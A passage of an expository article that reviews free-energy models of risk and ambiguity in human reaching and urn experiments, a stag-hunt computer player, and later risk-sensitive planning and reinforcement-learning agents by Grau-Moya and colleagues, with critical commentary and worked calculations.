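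This could add to the effect, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The error in the estimated chance is nearly four times as large with the full cover as with the half-width one, while the model's bonus for ambiguity is about three and a half times as large for a mild optimist. Because the two grow at almost the same rate, only a narrow range of β would produce the switch, with the bonus outweighing the error for partly covered bars but not for fully covered ones.

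Another possible explanation is that people judged the hidden bar by the size of its cover. At the accuracy assumed in this experiment, the visible bar in a probe trial was about 1.6 cm wide, while the full cover was a grey strip about 3.5 cm wide that left no green showing. Drawing covers of the same width over bars of different sizes would test this.

### Does feedback turn ambiguity into risk?

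Ellsberg's puzzle concerns a single choice with no chance to learn, but participants in Tübingen made hundreds of choices and often saw the answer afterwards. They could have learned how often unknown urns turned out well, even without knowing the composition of each new urn. The unknown urn would then be a two-stage lottery, first over compositions and then over balls, with an overall 50% chance of a good outcome, so choosing it would involve risk rather than ambiguity.

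The free energy model distorts the person's belief about the urn's composition on the current trial, however well the person knows the range of urns. If the person already considers all compositions equally likely, the model's predictions for an empty sample therefore do not change with practice.

The possible urn mixtures were not equally likely in the experiment. The urn was half red in every probe trial and in one in eleven ordinary trials, and an empty sample looked the same in both. About 55% of the unseen urns were therefore half red. A pessimist with β = −5 who had learned this would value the unseen urn at 0.37 instead of 0.32, and would choose the known urn 78% of the time instead of 85%. If participants learned the real distribution, a fit that assumes equally likely mixtures underestimates their pessimism.

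It is uncertain how much participants in the urn task learned, because they saw the contents of the unknown urn only when they chose it. Those who avoided it therefore got the least evidence against their fears. The target task did not have this problem, since most people chose the covered bars, saw them uncovered again and again, and still preferred them. But they had no reason to change in the probe trials, where both options were equally good on average.

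The published analysis pools each person's trials, so it does not show whether the preferences faded. Comparing early and late choices would help to settle this, and so would showing people the contents of the unknown urn whichever urn they pick. The preferences may well have lasted, as attitudes to risk did in the nine-day study of motor planning.

### Later tests of limited computing resources

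Braun moved to Ulm University, where his group tested the theory's other claim, that α reflects how much computation a person can do. The 2016 study fitted α to people's choices without varying their computational resources. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018), Schach, Gottwald and Braun varied how much time people had to plan.

Ten people reached for one of four overlapping targets. They had to start within 300 milliseconds of seeing which target to hit, or within a shorter limit set for each person. The time for the movement was the same in both conditions. Reaction times averaged 202 milliseconds with the longer limit and 154 with the shorter one. With less time to plan, people's reaches were more scattered and hit the target less often. Their peak speed was also about 4% higher, but the difference in scatter remained when the researchers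 compared movements of similar speed.

The researchers then measured how much information the end of a movement carried about which target the person had been shown. It fell from 1.56 bits to 1.42 bits under the tighter limit. The theory gives a maximum hit rate for that amount of information and each person's natural unsteadiness. On a scale where 0% is the best hit rate possible without any information and 100% is this maximum, people averaged over 92%. When one target was much more likely than the others, they hit the target about as often with less information, as the theory predicts, but fell further short of the maximum.

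This supports the resource interpretation better than a fitted α can, because the experimenters changed a resource and precision changed with it. But many theories predict that hurried movements are less precise, as Schach and colleagues acknowledge, so the more distinctive result is how close people came to the limit. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* extends the approach to people who prepare for several possible targets at once and relates it to activity in the parietal and frontal cortex.

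Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues tested a prediction about people who are still adapting (*Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning*, 2023). Ten people steered a cursor while the experimenters rotated its direction by a changing angle, first through one sequence of angles and then in reverse order. People lagged behind the changes, so their responses to the same angle depended on the order. Equations in physics called fluctuation theorems relate this kind of lag to the energy a system wastes. Applied to learning, one of them predicts that a certain average, calculated from the errors the changing angles impose, equals exactly 1.

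For eight of the ten people, the 99% confidence interval contained 1. When the researchers shuffled the responses, only about two of the ten intervals contained 1 on average, so the agreement is not automatic. But many of the intervals were very wide, including one from 0.03 to 138 and another from 0.26 to nearly 49,000. Three participants had also adapted to less than half of the rotation. The results are compatible with the prediction, but with only 20 repetitions per person, they barely test its exact value. Neither Ulm study included an option with unknown odds, so they provide no evidence about β or why it changed sign between the urns and the bars.

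## From a risk-sensitive computer player to artificial agents

In the 2013 study, the hidden variable was another player's willingness to cooperate. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. The stag is worth more, but catching it takes both players, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Tübingen version, all payoffs were zero or negative. If both players chose stag, each got 0. A player who chose stag alone got −1, and a player who chose hare got −0.5 whatever the other did. Choosing stag together was best for both, but hare was safer for a player who doubted the other would cooperate.

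Six students played against a computer that used the free energy value to make its choices. The experimenters could therefore set the computer's β and watch how the students responded.

### How the computer chose

The computer assumed that its partner chose stag with some fixed probability x, and it began by treating every x as equally likely. After the partner had chosen stag s times and hare h times, its belief was proportional to

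xˢ(1 − x)ʰ

For a known x, choosing stag has an average payoff of −(1 − x). The free energy value of stag is therefore

V(stag) = (1/β) log E[exp(−β(1 − x))]

where the average is over the computer's belief about x. The value of hare is always −0.5. The computer then chose between the two with the usual rule, in which α sets how reliably the better option wins.

On its first move, an optimistic computer with β = +20 values stag at −0.15. At α = 10, it cooperates about 97% of the time. With β = −10 it values stag at −0.77 and cooperates about 6% of the time, and with β near zero the two options tie. At α = 2, the optimist's 97% drops to 67%. (These and the next two percentages are new calculations.)

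Experience can outweigh the computer's attitude to risk. With α = 10 and β = −10, it cooperates about 74% of the time once its partner has chosen stag three times in a row. But with β = +20, it cooperates about 88% of the time even after seeing one stag and two hares. Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated two such players with these histories, and both had settled on stag by the 25th round. In their other simulations, two optimists usually cooperated and two pessimists usually did not. When an optimist met a pessimist, the one whose β was further from zero tended to determine whether they cooperated.

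In the model, this is the same problem as the 2016 urn task. Stag corresponds to the unknown urn, hare to the known one, and each choice by the partner to a ball drawn from the unknown urn. Unlike an urn, however, a partner can react to what the player does.

### What the participants did

Participants pushed the handle towards a target bar 15 to 25 cm away. After 3 cm they crossed a decision line, on the left to choose stag or on the right to choose hare, and then saw the computer's choice. If both players had chosen stag, there was no force for the rest of the way. Otherwise the robot pulled back like a spring, with a force that grew by 0.95 newtons per centimetre if the participant had chosen hare, and by 1.9 if only the participant had chosen stag. With the target at 20 cm, a participant who alone chose stag was pushing against about 32 newtons by the end, roughly the weight of 3.3 kg.

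Each person played 25 rounds with each of 80 computer players, whose β was −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20. The computers had an α of 10 in the first session and 2 in the second. During practice, a bar on the screen showed the computer's attitude to risk, but afterwards people had to work it out from its choices. They knew that they would face a new computer player every 25 rounds and that each one could learn.

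People cooperated more with computers that had a higher β. The trend was clearer at α = 10 (p < 0.001) than at α = 2 (p < 0.05). People therefore adapted to their partner, but we can infer little from this about their own attitude to uncertainty. Because optimistic computers choose stag more often, anyone who responds to a partner's past choices will cooperate more with them.

In a second, more informative analysis, the researchers looked at moments in the second session when the computer had chosen stag about half the time. A player who considers only that frequency has no reason to prefer either option, whether it comes from two rounds or ten. A player with a nonzero β should prefer one option after two rounds, but less strongly after ten. After one stag and one hare, three participants cooperated significantly more than half the time, one cooperated significantly less, and two showed no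 clear preference. After ten rounds, nobody's choices differed significantly from an even split.

The comparison also addresses an objection about the forces. People may not find twice the force exactly twice as bad, which could make them prefer stag or hare when the odds are even. But that preference should be just as strong after ten rounds as after two. The result after ten rounds is less certain because exact even splits were rare by then, so the researchers had to include cases in which the computer had cooperated 40% to 60% of the time. A non-significant result also does not show that the preferences had disappeared.

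A more serious difficulty is that participants knew the computer could learn. Choosing stag early raises its estimate that the participant will cooperate, which benefits the participant in later rounds. A forward-looking expected-utility maximizer could therefore favour stag in round three but no longer do so by round eleven, when fewer rounds remain and the computer's estimate is harder to change. This could explain the three people who cooperated early, though not the one who refused. The researchers' model omits this incentive because it assumes that the partner cooperates with a fixed probability, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Pairing people with a computer that chooses stag at a fixed rate would remove the incentive.

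They also acknowledge that a person who expects partners to cooperate would make the same choices as an optimist. They reply that the computer players were balanced between optimists and pessimists, so participants had no statistical reason to expect cooperation. But the computers' choices depended on the participant's. Someone who tended to open with stag made each computer more cooperative, and so could have learned from 80 games that partners usually cooperate.

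Other experiments have found that people's attitudes to ordinary lotteries do not predict whether they cooperate in a stag hunt. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that limited trust in one's model of the partner may matter more than attitude to risk. Their study does not settle this, because they did not measure either attitude separately in the players.

### Planning several steps ahead

The computer player considered only the current round. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the same ideas to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is a standard model of such sequences. In each state, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action.

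Suppose the agent does not know these probabilities. Let θ stand for one possible set of them, and let μ be the agent's belief about θ. The value of action a in state s is then

V(s, a) = (1/β) log E_μ[exp(β E_θ[R + γF(s′)])]

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, F(s′) is that state's value and γ discounts future rewards. The inner average covers the chance outcomes for a given θ. As in the urn experiment, β bends only the belief about θ.

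The value of the state combines the values of its actions:

F(s) = (1/α) log E_ρ[exp(α V(s, a))]

where ρ is the agent's prior preference over actions. As α grows, F(s) approaches the value of the best action. At α near zero, it is the average value of the actions the agent would take out of habit.

Each state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The algorithm first sets every value to zero, then calculates the right-hand side for every state and repeats with the new values. The authors proved that this converges to a single solution, because each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound guarantees that every value is within 0.01 of the solution after 66 passes.

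They tested the planner on a small grid. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for each ordinary step. Some tiles pushed the agent onto a neighbouring tile with unknown probabilities. Optimistic agents (β = +400) planned routes through these tiles, while pessimistic agents (β = −400) avoided them. Agents with α = 3, which often chose a poor action, kept to broad corridors where a wrong step was less likely to end in a hole. Agents with α = 11 took narrow shortcuts.

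In a second test, the agent updated its belief whenever it landed on an unknown tile and then planned again. A low α made it explore more, but it kept choosing poorly after learning what the tiles did. An optimistic β also encouraged exploration, and its effect disappeared as the agent learned. A very optimistic agent could still stick to a bad route for a while, and the agent with the lowest β did better early in learning.

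These tests illustrate what the parameters do, but they do not show that the method beats other cautious planners. Averaging over θ also requires a lot of computation in larger problems.

### What Grau-Moya expected machines to gain

In the last chapter of his thesis, Grau-Moya proposed two ways to reduce the computation required: sampling possible worlds instead of averaging over all of them, and training a deep neural network to estimate the free energy value. He wanted to try the resulting agents on Atari video games, where he expected different settings to produce aggressive or cautious play. He also considered it an open problem how an agent should set α and β for itself.

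Grau-Moya based his hopes for artificial agents on the theory. He did not propose giving an agent the β values fitted to his participants, or copying how their attitudes changed between tasks. When he connected the planning algorithm to human behaviour, he suggested that experimenters could test whether people plan as the algorithm does.

In 2017 Grau-Moya published work on deep reinforcement learning with Haitham Bou-Ammar and Felix Leibfried, a co-author of the planning paper. By 2021 he was at the AI company DeepMind in London, in a safety team that also included Ortega and Tim Genewein, another co-author of the planning paper.

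### Learning the value from single outcomes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Many methods are model-free, which means that the agent does not learn how its surroundings work. It keeps an estimate v of how good a situation is and moves it a small step towards each new outcome x:

v ← v + η(x − v)

Here η is the step size, and v settles near the average outcome. The free energy value is harder to learn this way because it is the logarithm of an average, which a single outcome cannot estimate without bias.

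Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, offered a partial solution:

v ← v + 2η(x − v) / (1 + exp(−β(x − v)))

At β = 0, this is the ordinary rule. At β = −1, an outcome one point worse than expected moves the estimate 1.46 times as far as it would under the ordinary rule, while an outcome one point better moves it 0.54 times as far.

If outcomes are Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the rule settles at exactly the free energy value, v = m + βs²/2. An outcome δ above v is exp(−2δ(v − m)/s²) times as likely as one δ below it, and the rule gives the higher outcome exp(βδ) times as much weight. At this value of v, the two factors cancel for every δ.

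For other distributions the match is only approximate. The three-point shot from the basketball example has a free energy of 0.98 at β = −0.5, but by a new calculation this rule would converge to about 0.89. In the researchers' test with evenly spread outcomes, the estimates also differed from the true values, though they still rose with β.

They then trained agents to cross a grid beside water while a strong wind blew them off course half the time. The risk-neutral agent earned the highest average reward. Pessimistic agents took a longer route away from the water, and optimistic ones walked right beside it. The most pessimistic agent spent the least time in the water but did not always reach the goal.

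In a final test, agents chose repeatedly between a fixed payoff and a gamble. As β rose, they mostly demanded less from the gamble to take it. The pessimists also chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

### Putting the attitude into the training

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues changed what the agent experiences instead of how it learns. They used meta-learning, which trains an agent with memory on many related tasks until it can adapt to a new one. Earlier work had shown that such agents learn to behave like ideal Bayesian decision-makers, whose choices depend only on the average payoff.

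To make an agent sensitive to risk, the researchers biased the outcomes of its actions during training. After each action, the program drew ten possible next states from the true probabilities and selected one, favouring those the agent valued highly if β was positive and those it valued least if β was negative. An agent becomes bold when trained with a positive β and cautious when trained with a negative one.

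The rigged outcomes follow the bent belief q from the original formula, but the agent learns the average under q without the formula's penalty for bending the belief. For the basketball pessimist, this values the three-point shot at 0.547 points instead of 0.983. When β is small, the agent gives the variance twice the weight that the free energy value does. The paper acknowledges the difference but calls the two values very similar, which understates the gap in this example.

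For ambiguity, the researchers first trained 20 agents on urns of red, green and white marbles. The agents' estimates agreed for these colours but diverged when an unfamiliar colour appeared. Another agent saw only the average and spread of the 20 estimates. It trained on urns that also held blue marbles, which the first 20 had never seen. When blue marbles brought losses, it learned to avoid urns on which the 20 disagreed, and when they brought gains, it learned to choose those urns.

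The test used yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents. An agent that had bad experiences with blue marbles avoided urns containing yellow ones, and avoided them more often when they held more yellow marbles. An agent that had good experiences with blue marbles sought out the urns containing yellow ones. In a similar pair of agents on a grid, one avoided unfamiliar grey marbles and the other sought them out. The agent that avoided the grey marbles also collected slightly fewer of the good green ones.

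This may be an attitude to ambiguity or a learned belief that unfamiliar things are bad. An agent that has lost points on every blue marble has a reason to expect losses from a yellow one. Ellsberg's test, in which the winning colour changes, is meant to separate the two. The paper uses that argument in its theoretical part, but the winning colour does not change in its experiments.

The 2022 paper also models ambiguity differently from the urn experiment. It uses exponential bending only for risk. For ambiguity, it adopts Gilboa and Schmeidler's idea of several beliefs, which was the rival idea in the urn study, and the 20 agents serve as those beliefs.

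### What the later papers cite

None of these papers on artificial agents cites the human experiments. The planning paper's main sources are in control theory, machine learning and economics. Delétang and colleagues cite the planning paper for combining limited control with model uncertainty, and support their learning rule with research on human learning by Yael Niv and Samuel Gershman. In their 2022 paper, Grau-Moya and colleagues cite the planning paper for a proof technique and take their evidence about people from Ellsberg and from brain studies by other groups.

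The experiments' documented influence on the DeepMind papers came through shared mathematics and researchers. Ortega, who worked on the 2012 and 2016 experiments, is also the last named author of those papers.

Other connections are resemblances. The test in which Delétang and colleagues offered agents a fixed payoff or a gamble is similar to the 2011 experiment by Nagengast and colleagues. The closest parallel is with the 2016 reversal between urns and covered bars, because the 2022 paper argues that past experience could explain why an agent is cautious in one setting and bold in another. The paper does not mention the reversal, although it would have been an apt example. This suggests that the argument did not start from it, but the authors may well have had it in mind.

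Experimenters could easily test the idea in people by giving one group good outcomes and another group bad outcomes from one kind of hidden odds, then offering both groups a new kind.

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) treat trained agents much as a laboratory treats participants, and call them "experimental subjects". They change one feature of an agent's surroundings at a time to find out what drives its choices, just as probe trials separate explanations that ordinary trials cannot. But they say the approach came from their own earlier mistakes in interpreting agents and from the literature on causal inference, and they cite none of Grau-Moya's earlier work. It is unclear whether his research in 2025 and 2026 has returned to risk and ambiguity.
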